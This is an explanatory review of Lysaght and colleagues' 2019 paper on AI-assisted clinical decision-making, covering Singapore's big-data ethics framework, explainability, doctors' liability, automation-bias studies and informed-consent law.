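# "AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare" (Lysaght, Lim, Xafis and Ngiam, 2019): the paper, its ethics framework and its later use

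## The paper and the big-data ethics framework behind it

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that analyses patient data and gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, mostly on rules that human experts wrote. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, published in the *Asian Bioethics Review* in September 2019, Lysaght, Lim and colleagues examined newer systems that learn from data and set out the values that should guide the people who build and use them. They took five of the sixteen values in a general framework for decisions about health data and applied them to an imaginary hospital that is considering an app to predict which intensive care patients will survive.

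Two of the four authors were bioethicists at the National University of Singapore (NUS). Tamra Lysaght worked on the regulation of new medical technologies, from stem cells to health data, and had sat on Singapore's advisory council on AI and data ethics since 2018, according to her university profile, NUS Medicine's *Tamra Lysaght*. Vicki Xafis led the programme that produced the framework, according to a 2019 conference biography, Australasian Association of Bioethics & Health Law's *Vicki Xafis*. Hannah Yeefen Lim was a business law scholar at Nanyang Technological University with degrees in law and computer science. Kee Yuan Ngiam, a thyroid and endocrine surgeon at Singapore's National University Hospital, was the only clinician among the four and the only one who had not helped to write the framework.

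Lysaght and colleagues address both developers and implementers. Developers are the organisations and individuals who build and maintain the software. Implementers are the hospitals and health professionals who use it to deliver care, and the researchers who collect the data and test how well the algorithm works. A hospital that builds its own tool is both. Lysaght and colleagues want both groups to put controls in place that guard against harm but aren't so tight that health systems lose the benefit of the tools.

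### Decision support, with and without learning

An electronic health record holds information hospitals once kept on paper, such as a patient's history, symptoms, test results and treatments. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes a traditional CDSS as software that matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of clinical knowledge and shows the clinician the result. For example, a simple rule might display a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with a blood thinner the patient already takes. A person wrote that rule, and anyone who doubts it can look it up and challenge it.

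Developers of a machine-learning system give an algorithm the records of many earlier patients instead of writing its rules themselves. The algorithm adjusts its internal weights until its predictions fit what happened to those patients. Lysaght and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where the system uses the symptoms, examinations, laboratory tests, treatments and outcomes of diagnosed patients to work out a possible diagnosis for a new patient with similar traits. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* explains that an expert system depends on the quality of the experts' knowledge, while a machine-learning system depends on the quality, completeness and relevance of its data. Most systems are still expert systems.

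Some learning systems keep changing after a hospital installs them, as new records come in, while others stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Lysaght and colleagues mostly mean the first kind, but they do not separate the two strictly, and their example of a diagnostic CDSS makes recommendations with algorithms that typically follow rules from clinical guidelines. Ngiam later took a cautious position in a slide presentation, *Emerging Ethical Challenges of Healthcare Digitalisation*, calling for strict versioning of each improved model, without continuous self-improvement.

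Lysaght and colleagues argue that learning systems need an ethics of their own because earlier writing on CDSS dealt with hard-coded software and vetted data. Those earlier systems also often used patented methods that anyone could inspect, whereas the large data sets behind a learning system may stay closed to the public. This is a fair point about degree but weaker as a claim of novelty, because the early computer systems of the 1970s had already raised questions about physicians' autonomy and about who is at fault when a doctor follows a system that cannot fully explain itself. The authors' more careful claim that AI makes such issues "more acute" is easier to defend.

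Three examples carry the discussion:

- **Diagnosis.** A CDSS monitors the health record as the clinician fills it in, draws on laboratory, radiology and genetic results, and suggests a diagnosis or warns of a problem with the treatment plan.
- **Risk calculation.** The same predictions serve other parties. A public health system could estimate which patients will need to come back to hospital, and a private insurer could set premiums by how likely a person with diabetes is to follow the prescribed plan.
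- **Learning healthcare systems.** These are health systems that produce knowledge out of routine care and feed it back into practice, for instance by finding out whether a generic drug is more cost-effective than an expensive branded one.

The authors identify four issues. The first is accountability and transparency, which covers whose decision prevails when a doctor and the system disagree, and whether anyone can tell how the system reached its conclusion. The second is harm to groups through biases in the algorithms. Both have to be weighed against the third, the public interest in more efficient healthcare, which depends on patient data flowing freely and quickly. The fourth is the doctor's double role. Once a system learns from the health record, every entry is also research data, and the system works better when doctors make their entries in a structured form. A doctor may then feel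 that careful record-keeping for the system gets in the way of looking after the patient.

### Where the Framework came from

Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) set out the general framework in *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research* (from here on, the Framework). "Big data" here means large amounts of varied data from many sources, which computers can transmit and analyse very quickly. Xafis and colleagues thought such data needed new guidance because two older protections were becoming less effective. Removing names from records does not guarantee anonymity once someone links several data sets, and researchers can hardly ask each person to consent to uses that nobody foresaw.

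The Framework came out of SHAPES (Science, Health and Policy-relevant Ethics in Singapore), a programme at the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics that Singapore's National Medical Research Council funds. In 2018 SHAPES convened a working group of twelve people from universities in Singapore, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its co-chairs were Graeme Laurie, a professor at Edinburgh's law school, and E Shyong Tai, from the endocrinology division of the National University Hospital. They introduced the Framework in an editorial, Laurie and Tai (2019), in *Delivering a Practical Framework for Ethical Decision-Making Involving Big Data in Health*. The same special issue contains six "domain papers" that each apply the Framework to one area. One is the paper on AI, and the other five deal with open data repositories, precision medicine, evidence from real-world data, public-private partnerships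 and cross-sector data.

The group chose its values by discussion. At a full-day meeting, the members drew up a longer list, then merged overlapping values and dropped those that had too little relevance to big data. They looked for definitions that non-experts could follow and did not try to settle what philosophers mean by justice or privacy. The audience at a conference in late 2018 gave written comments on each domain. The group then revised the draft and sent it to seven outside experts, including Florencia Luna, whose work on vulnerability the Framework cites, and Kenneth Goodman, who had written on the ethics of decision support.

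Xafis and colleagues describe comments from specialists, clinician-researchers and government officials, but mention no patients. During the drafting, Schaefer, Labude and Xafis promised in *What's the Big Deal About Big Data* to have a draft for public consultation by March 2019, but the published account of the feedback does not mention one. This is a little awkward because the framework includes stakeholder engagement among its values.

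### Three concerns and sixteen values

The framework has three overarching concerns, separate from its list of values, that apply to every decision about big data. One is *respect for persons*, a moral attitude towards individuals and groups that people show largely in how they communicate. The group understood it broadly enough to fit cultures that put less weight on individual autonomy, and left it off the list because many of those values already involve it. Another is *social licence*, the public's positive expectations about whether an activity is legitimate. An organisation cannot assume it has social licence, even where every individual has signed a consent form.

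The third concern is *vulnerability and power*. Xafis and colleagues define vulnerability as a greater susceptibility to systemic disadvantage, or a reduced chance to flourish, because of physical, psychological or social circumstances. A person may be vulnerable in one setting but not in another. Attempts to protect vulnerable people can also harm them. For example, researchers long kept pregnant women out of drug trials for their own safety, which left them with medicines that nobody had tested adequately in pregnancy. Power matters because those who control large databases can sort the people in them, who often cannot find out who holds what about them.

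The sixteen values are either substantive, meaning the outcome of a decision should realise them, or procedural, meaning they should guide how people reach the decision. For example, two people may disagree on the substantive question of which patients a health service should treat first and still agree on a fair procedure for deciding.

| Value | Kind | Meaning in the Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | Substantive | Reducing the possibility of real or perceived harm to persons |
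| Integrity | Substantive | Acting in line with personal, scientific or professional values |
| Justice | Substantive | Fair and respectful treatment, with a fair spread of benefits and burdens |
| Liberty/autonomy | Substantive | Freedom from coercion; the capacity for self-determination |
| Privacy | Substantive | Control over access to information about persons |
| Proportionality | Substantive | Means that are necessary and appropriate to the end |
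| Public benefit | Substantive | The overall good that society receives from a project |
| Solidarity | Substantive | Commitment to share costs and benefits with others one recognises as relevantly alike |
| Stewardship | Substantive | Taking care of data while promoting its value and use |
| Accountability | Procedural | Scrutiny of decisions, and responsibility for their consequences |
| Consistency | Procedural | The same standards for relevantly similar situations |
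| Engagement | Procedural | Involvement of stakeholders that has some influence on the activity |
| Reasonableness | Procedural | Appeal to reasons that people widely recognise as relevant and fair |
| Reflexivity | Procedural | Reflecting on, and responding to, uncertainty and conflicts of interest |
| Transparency | Procedural | Openness of decisions and processes to public scrutiny |
| Trustworthiness | Procedural | Being worthy of trust, for people and institutions as well as data and systems |

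The group concedes that the two kinds are not sharply distinct. Proportionality, for example, reads more like an instruction for weighing things than an outcome.

### Six steps, and no ranking

To get from values to a decision, the Framework's users go through six steps, which the group adapted from existing procedures in healthcare ethics:

1. State the ethical problem clearly.
2. Identify the relevant values, the substantive and the procedural ones separately.
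3. Identify the possible actions, with an eye to policy and law.
4. Weigh the ethical merit of the options in light of the values and the context.
5. Select the option with the strongest ethical weight, and reflect on how one's own position and interests have influenced the choice.
6. Communicate the decision transparently to everyone with a stake in it.

The first three steps loop, since thinking about a possible action often brings up a value that nobody had noticed. Step four is the hard one. It uses deliberative balancing, which means giving reasons why one value outweighs another in a particular case. Suppose a hospital wants to share a data set, which would benefit the public but weaken privacy. The hospital has to justify putting one value ahead of the other, since counting the values on each side isn't enough. It then has to take measures to limit the resulting harm.

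The domain papers follow the steps loosely. Lysaght and colleagues work through their intensive care case under four headings. One covers gathering facts, which is not one of the six steps, and none covers communicating the decision.

Xafis and colleagues give all values equal weight at the start, because a hidden priority would push users towards a position when they should be exploring the problem. Laws and regulations rank values and turn the ranking into obligations, whereas the group wanted a tool for thinking, which must leave the conclusion open. They also doubt that anyone can describe a single way to resolve conflicts between values without reference to a specific context.

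Their reason for not basing the Framework on one moral theory is more practical. Utilitarian, libertarian and human rights theories may each give a definite answer with less reflection, but each is contentious, and a committee whose members disagree about theory would never get to discussing the case. Such a committee can work from values that several theories share, an approach the group traces to the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress.

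Two ethics committees could follow the six steps with the same facts and reach opposite decisions, each with respectable reasons. Laurie and Tai accept this when they write of cases with "more than one 'right' approach". The steps are useful because they make it harder to overlook a value or hide the reasons for a choice. But Xafis and colleagues make the stronger claim that such procedures lead to robustly justified conclusions. They support it with worked cases but offer no comparison with committees that decide without the Framework. They also require users to have insight, sound judgement and tolerance of uncertainty, which a list of steps cannot supply.

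### The five values for AI

Lysaght and colleagues select three substantive values and two procedural ones for AI-assisted clinical decision support systems (CDSS). The substantive values are professional integrity, which means preserving the doctor's judgement and duties to the patient; justice, which concerns the biases a system may pick up from its data; and public benefit, which concerns the gains needed to justify any harm. The procedural values are transparency, which covers whether the system can explain its recommendations, and accountability, which covers who is responsible for the decision.

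The choice seems less unusual when compared with the other domain papers. An overview booklet, NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, lists the values used in each of the six papers. Public benefit and transparency appear in all of them. Integrity appears in only two, the paper on AI and the one on real-world data, where the concern is that a drug company might influence the research it pays for. Solidarity and consistency do not appear in any of the papers.

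Lysaght and colleagues' account of public benefit is in slight tension with the Framework. They put efficient health systems at the centre of public benefit, whereas Xafis and colleagues, in a footnote, class efficiency and economy as considerations that always matter but are not ethical values. The two positions are compatible only if the savings from efficiency benefit someone, so a hospital that defends a CDSS on this ground should be able to say how it used the money.

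The Framework includes autonomy, privacy and harm minimisation, but none of them is among the paper's five values. These omissions are striking in a paper about the care of individual patients, especially the omission of autonomy. The authors say their five are the most salient of the values that can conflict, not the only relevant ones, and they address the missing values elsewhere. They treat informed consent as a question of transparency, patient data as part of the trade-off with efficient healthcare, and the duty to minimise harm as a condition on public benefit. Patients' wishes are therefore weighed mainly through the duties of doctors and developers, not as a separate value.

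## Explainability, over-reliance and the doctor's responsibility

When a CDSS and a doctor disagree about a patient, the doctor needs a way to tell which is wrong. Lysaght and colleagues rely on explainability, the degree to which users can find out how a system reached its recommendation. They admit that even software engineers cannot decipher some machine-learning methods. They then set two conflicting standards for how much a doctor has to understand.

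### What a doctor has to understand

One standard treats a CDSS like an X-ray machine. Doctors don't need to know how the machine works inside, but they must know how well it performs and where it fails. By the same reasoning, a doctor may use a CDSS whose developers have validated it and published its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). The other standard, which falls under the value of transparency, is that implementers should be able to query each step and should not rely on the system if they don't understand the logic behind a recommendation.

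Take a hypothetical tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Half of the alarms are wrong, but a patient without an alarm is very probably healthy. A doctor can work out both facts if she knows how well the tool performs and how common the illness is among her own patients. If only 20 of the 1,000 were ill, the same tool would give 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. But she cannot tell from these figures which alarms to believe. If she could see that an alarm was based on, say, a blood result that the laboratory has since corrected, she could dismiss that alarm and keep the others.

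Lysaght and colleagues write that published performance data would let a clinician understand how the algorithm weights its data. This confuses how well a tool performs with how it makes its predictions. Two tools can have the same 90% performance figures and base their predictions on entirely different factors.

The best argument for the performance standard is that the stricter rule would bar doctors from using an opaque tool even if trials showed that it reduces errors. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) defend clinicians' authority over AI, but they too hold that a doctor who declines such a tool without justification fails in her professional responsibility. There is also some doubt about how much explanations matter. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, compared four commonly studied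 factors and found that the correctness of the advice and the doctor's prior attitude to AI had more consistent effects than explainability and the doctor's expertise.

The case for requiring doctors to understand the logic starts from a weakness in the X-ray comparison, which is that an X-ray machine makes an image for the doctor to interpret, while a CDSS produces an interpretation itself. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) describe an experimental system, never deployed, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. This rule would probably have looked accurate in a test on further records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who saw that the system treated asthma as lowering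 a patient's risk could have spotted the mistake at once.

This argument assumes that doctors who see an explanation will notice its flaws. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

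Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, where radiologists followed a wrong first answer in 63% to 80% of cases. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning followed the advice 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those given only the diagnosis. The gain came mainly because radiologists followed correct advice more often when it came with reasoning, and because GPT-4 was right slightly more often in that format (80% of cases against 75%).

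Other results are mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), researchers showed doctors an AI's answer and then its reasoning. Misleading answers held the doctors back, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates are very imprecise. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

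On this evidence, it would be unwise to rely on busy doctors to catch errors by reading explanations. Developers or a hospital committee can find flaws like the asthma rule by inspecting a model before anyone uses it. Explainability therefore seems easier to defend as a duty to open the system to inspection than as a test for doctors to apply to each recommendation.

### Who answers for the decision

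Lysaght and colleagues hold developers responsible for making recommendations explainable, and the treating doctor responsible for every clinical decision, whatever the system recommended. They also want developers to program the system so that a qualified professional remains the final decision-maker.

"AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare" considers a doctor who overrides correct advice from an AI system. The system has taken account of information about the patient's symptoms that the doctor could reasonably be expected to know, but the doctor neglects that information, misdiagnoses the patient and causes harm. The doctor's reasoning would then come under scrutiny, and a record of how the system weighted each factor would help to show whether the doctor had overlooked something. The patient would have to prove that the doctor's failure to interpret the recommendation deprived them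 of the chance of a better outcome. The paper adds that such judgements were untested, and that Singapore's courts apply a different standard of care to advice than to diagnosis and treatment.

The doctor's fault in this case is neglecting the symptoms, and the system's output is evidence of that. This is sensible, because it means that disagreeing with a machine is not negligent in itself. It is less clear what should happen to a doctor who overrides the system because she can't follow its logic, as the transparency rule requires. Lysaght and colleagues suggest that such disputes might not arise if AI tools remain decision support, subject to a doctor's final interpretation. This seems backwards, because a doctor can only override a system if she has the final say.

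Smith and colleagues object that this kind of arrangement makes the doctor a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. Companies market their systems as able to find what doctors can't, then expect doctors to catch the systems' mistakes. A doctor is at fault if she follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice, but an opaque system gives her no way to tell whether its advice is right. Her employer will usually pay the damages, but a lawsuit can still harm her professionally and personally, and the company still has little reason to make its product safer.

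Lysaght and colleagues could reply that, under their framework, a doctor should never rely on a recommendation she doesn't understand, and that a developer whose system gives no explanations has already failed in its own duty. Smith and colleagues concede that their objection has "less bite" against a system that gives adequate explanations, though they doubt that explanations will stay manageable as systems grow more complex. But the reply protects the doctor only if refusing to use the system is safe, and refusing can also harm the patient.

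Smith and colleagues propose that companies, clinicians and hospitals share moral responsibility under criteria they agree before anyone uses the system. A company sells the product voluntarily and can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that doctors will sometimes miss the error. This is an ethical claim, and courts may see it differently. The proposal still holds doctors responsible for reckless decisions and for following obviously dangerous advice. Even so, it is a good reason to reject the idea that developers owe only an explanation.

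Doctors themselves mostly accept the blame. For *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 doctors at a large public hospital in Singapore. Lim also co-wrote the 2019 paper. The interviewers described a surgeon whose patient, a tourist from South India, develops an infection after an operation. A clinical decision support system (CDSS) trained on data from the hospital's own patients recommends a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which works against few kinds of bacteria. The patient later turns out to carry a resistant strain that is common in India but rare in Singapore.

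Of the 30 doctors, 22 (73%) said the doctor should be liable if the surgeon follows the advice and the patient gets worse. Half would have overridden the system and prescribed a broader antibiotic, while ten would have followed it. Fourteen realised that the system might not suit a foreign patient only when the interviewer asked about its data, and six never addressed the problem. Most of these doctors therefore accepted liability for a kind of error they had not noticed unprompted. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, and two thirds of the doctors had no prior knowledge of such systems.

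Interviews elsewhere suggest that people can hold clinicians responsible and still want others to share the burden. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, developers and administrators in one English hospital trust. Clinicians were held primarily responsible by 28 (70%), while 23 (57.5%) wanted developers or the institution to share responsibility, so at least 11 held both views. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 professionals, including a cardiologist who described the override problem almost exactly. He said people would ask why he had rejected advice that proved correct, yet he would still be responsible if the advice proved wrong. Several participants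 said that without clear rules they would protect themselves by falling back on conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended.

### Over-reliance and the training remedy

Lysaght and colleagues mention the concern that doctors will become over-reliant and complacent, and they ask hospitals to train doctors in the benefits and pitfalls of the tools. But in their intensive care case, they write that there is "currently no evidence" that doctors will rely on a clinical decision support system so heavily that they disregard their own judgement.

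Researchers had studied this problem for years as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most studies found better overall performance with a CDSS, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias mainly in diagnostic tasks where the advice is hard to check, but warned that few studies had reported a statistical comparison with a control group. In January 2019, eight months before the paper came out, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* described how people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their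 shift is ending.

The statement is defensible if it refers only to doctors leaving all judgement to an app that did not yet exist. It was wrong as a description of what researchers knew in 2019 about doctors and decision support. It also fits poorly with the paper's call for training, which would have little purpose if there were no risk.

Later experiments found large effects from over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Hospitals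 would be unlikely to keep a tool that is wrong this often, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often harm occurs in practice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a more direct test of training. In the study, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the control group received error-free suggestions, while the other group received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower,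 or 18.3 points lower for their top diagnosis.

The trial shows that a serious risk of over-reliance remains after 20 hours of training, so a hospital can't treat a course as sufficient protection. Patel goes too far in concluding that over-reliance is not an education problem at all. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

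Another option is to require doctors to form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to do this. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis, while suggestions that came after doctors had formed a hypothesis brought little benefit. Deciding first also doesn't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that such "false confirmation" affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate both are.

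Everyday use already puts some strain on the habit of checking. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen said the decision remained with the doctor, but three described cases where the AI had risked influencing them strongly. Nine used it to confirm what they already thought, often because no senior colleague was available. One trainee pointed out that a doctor needs some knowledge to notice a wrong answer.

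### Prediction, conversation and the final say

Lysaght and colleagues expected the danger of over-reliance to vary with the type of decision. Diagnosis is mainly statistical prediction, and AI was becoming as good as doctors at it. But choosing a treatment requires a conversation about the patient's values, goals and preferences. They thought humans "far better" at this because AI could not yet detect context and social cues.

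The claim about prediction has held up, but the claim about conversation looks much weaker now, and it is no longer safe to assume that machines can't find the right words. Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, had 30 people rate written replies to nine situations, such as delivering difficult news. Replies from two chatbots each scored 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, while those from health professionals scored 2.6. The professionals were recruited through an online platform and wrote short answers for modest pay, and raters tended to prefer longer replies, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors talk to patients at the bedside. But the chatbot replies date from January 2024, and the models that wrote them are now several generations old.

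Doctors do not always handle values well either. When the Singapore interviewers described a patient who refuses the recommended antibiotic for fear of side effects, only ten of the 30 doctors suggested looking for an alternative. Many of the others would have tried to persuade the patient to take it. Huang and colleagues worry that an AI recommendation could make this worse, because the doctor would push a treatment that seems more precise.

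Omeljančiuk and colleagues offer a better reason to keep a human in charge. An accurate prediction doesn't settle what is right for a particular patient, and someone has to answer to the patient for that choice. They think an AI system cannot bear this responsibility. Their argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at conversation, so progress in AI doesn't undermine it in the same way. But it doesn't show that a doctor's diagnosis will be more accurate than an AI system's.

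Lysaght and colleagues also hoped that AI would take over the statistics and leave doctors more time for their patients. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubted this because doctors would have to check the machine's output, and hospitals might use any time saved to treat more patients, since patient numbers are easier to measure than care.

Giving a doctor the final say can lead to worse decisions when the AI does better alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes in detail. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.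 The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources.

The radiology experiment suggests where the loss arises. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80 of every 100 cases. Radiologists rejected 6% to 9% of its correct advice, or about five to seven right diagnoses per 100 cases. They also rejected about 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses, but did not necessarily find the right ones. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so their corrections cannot have made up for the right diagnoses they rejected.

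Both experiments used written cases in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts, and neither measured harm to patients. A doctor may add more on a ward, where she can examine the patient and notice errors in the record. But newer models are considerably better than GPT-4, so the disadvantage of giving a human the final say has probably grown for tasks that resemble these cases.

Lysaght and colleagues require a human final decision-maker only "at this present time", which leaves room to revise the rule for particular tasks. They also ask hospitals to support claims about an AI tool's benefits with quality evidence, not theory. The same demand could apply to human oversight. One administrator in the English study said the hospital logs each AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it. If hospitals linked such logs to patient outcomes, they could find out where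 overriding the system helps and where it does harm.

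## Consent, patient data and harm to groups

Lysaght and colleagues want doctors to know the limits of a CDSS, but they leave open how much a doctor must tell the patient about those limits. They start from the usual rule of informed consent, under which a doctor must disclose material information, meaning information that a patient would consider important and that is likely to influence the patient's decision. They write that it is "unclear" how much about an algorithm, its limitations and its influence on the doctor counts as material.

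### Telling patients about AI

The paper cites a judgment that partly answers this question. In *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien and another* (2017), the Singapore Court of Appeal heard the case of a Malaysian businessman whose scan showed two suspicious spots on his pancreas. Another type of scan found nothing, and a panel of specialists could not tell whether one spot was a tumour or a build-up of normal cells. He had major surgery, suffered life-threatening complications and sued for negligent diagnosis and advice, arguing that the operation had been unnecessary. He lost, but the court used the case to change the law.

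Until then, Singapore's judges had applied one test, called the Bolam test after a 1957 English case, to everything a doctor did. Under it, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would support what she did and their opinion is logical. The court kept the test for diagnosis and treatment, where the patient is mostly passive and the disputes are largely scientific. It dropped the test for advice, because the patient has to decide at that stage.

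Lysaght and colleagues call diagnosis, advice and treatment "stages". The court preferred "aspects" because the three overlap, as when a doctor has to advise a patient about a risky diagnostic test. A CDSS makes the overlap more common, since the same recommendation can shape both the diagnosis and the doctor's advice to the patient.

For advice, the court set three questions:

1. Was the information material? It was if a reasonable person in the patient's position would have wanted it, or if the doctor knew or had reason to believe that it mattered to this patient.
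2. Did the doctor have the information? If she did not, any complaint concerns her diagnosis or treatment, and the Bolam test applies.
3. Did the doctor have a good reason to withhold it? The doctor has to show that she did.

How material a risk is depends on how likely and serious it is. The court also held that information other than risks can be material. If a diagnosis is uncertain, for example, the patient may need to know how uncertain it is, why, and whether further tests would help. But the court warned against an "information dump" that leaves the patient more confused.

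Lysaght and colleagues cite the judgment for its separate standards of care but do not apply its account of materiality to their own question, although it would have helped them. A patient will rarely need to know how an algorithm weights blood pressure against age. But if a doctor proposes an invasive biopsy only because of an alarm, and half of the tool's alarms are wrong, most patients would want to know that. They would probably also want to know if the tool had been trained on data from patients very unlike them. The tool's role matters much less once an ordinary laboratory test has confirmed the diagnosis.

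The question of what the doctor knew is harder to apply to an opaque system, because a doctor cannot withhold reasons that nobody can extract from the software. The patient would have to argue that relying on such a system was itself negligent, and a court would then judge the doctor by what other doctors accept. A doctor who knows little about her tools may therefore face a more favourable test, so hospitals have good reason to require her to know the tools' error rates.

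Parliament changed the test for advice again in October 2020, with effect from July 2022. Tin and Cheng, in *Medicine and the Law*, note that the change does not affect the law on diagnosis and treatment. Under section 37 of the Civil Law Act, which Singapore Statutes Online publishes as the *Civil Law Act 1909*, doctors meet the standard if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts what they did as reasonable practice and that opinion is logical. This looks like a return to the Bolam test. However, doctors can rely on their peers' opinion only if it requires them to give the patient two kinds of information:

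- what a person in the same circumstances would reasonably require to make an informed decision; and
- what the doctor knows, or ought to know, is material to this particular patient.

The peers may accept withholding information from a patient only with a reasonable justification, and the fear that the patient would refuse a beneficial procedure is not enough by itself. The law firm Kennedys, in *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, describes the section as an attempt to balance the doctor-centred and patient-centred tests. The section changed who sets the standard more than what a patient can expect to hear, because a court now starts from professional opinion and checks whether it meets these conditions.

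The section is also more specific about when a patient's individual concerns count. Either the patient must have expressed them to the doctor, or they should be apparent from records that the doctor can reasonably access and ought to review. In one of the Act's illustrations, a patient considering a knee replacement has an unusual worry about dry skin, which the patient mentioned a year earlier to another doctor at the same hospital. The new doctor ought to know about it from the notes. By the same logic, a note that a patient distrusts automated diagnosis could mean that the use of a CDSS is material to that patient.

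None of the Act's illustrations involves software. Two years after section 37 took effect, Tan and Gunasekaran found in *Understanding Section 37's Impact on the Duty to Advise* that "significant uncertainties persist" about liability.

These rules are arguably sufficient for AI, because they already cover any fact about a tool that would change a patient's decision, and doctors do not list every other aid they use. A separate consent form for each algorithm would add paperwork and give most patients little information. But the protection for individual concerns depends largely on patients raising them, and patients cannot ask about a tool they don't know exists. A short general notice that the hospital uses a CDSS would deal with this, and the ordinary test could then determine what a doctor has to explain about a particular decision. Lysaght and colleagues ask for disclosure in their intensive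 care case, but do not make it a general rule.

### Consent to the use of data

It is much harder to explain to patients what they are agreeing to when their records become training data than when they have an operation. Xafis and colleagues treat consent as a person's agreement to take on the risks of an activity, so someone has to be able to state those risks. Once several organisations have linked their data sets, the hospital that collected a record often can't state them, and going back to patients for fresh consent is expensive and slow.

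Consent also protects only the person who gives it. Suppose researchers find that a certain gene raises the risk of an illness. Xafis and colleagues point out that such a finding can affect the insurance costs or social standing of anyone known to carry the gene, even those who never become ill. Many of them will have taken no part in the research, so nobody asked for their consent.

Lysaght and colleagues suggest that administrators could avoid the problem by analysing aggregated, de-identified data. But they add that no data can be truly de-identified, citing a 2017 book on data protection by their co-author Lim. Xafis and colleagues describe three risks. Someone might match a record to a named person, discover that a person belongs to a group, such as the patients on a cancer register, or infer something about a person with high confidence from the released data. Such inference is close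 to what a CDSS does when it predicts an illness from other traits, so a more accurate model can also be more useful to an intruder.

Taken literally, Lim's claim is too strong, because the total number of diabetics in a country identifies nobody. For detailed patient records, it is a sensible warning. Xafis and colleagues describe privacy models, which set conditions that a data set must meet to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But these models were designed for data sets that do not change. A hospital that keeps adding records and linking them to other sources needs a guarantee that still holds after the data sets are combined, and the data must remain linkable enough to be useful.

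Doctors are involved in this because they write the records. Lysaght and colleagues explain that medicine and research justify risk differently. A doctor weighs a treatment's risks against the expected benefit to the patient, whereas a researcher may expose participants to some risk to gain knowledge that helps others. With a learning CDSS, the same entry in a health record serves both treatment and research. People whose records trained the system years ago also benefit less from it than today's patients.

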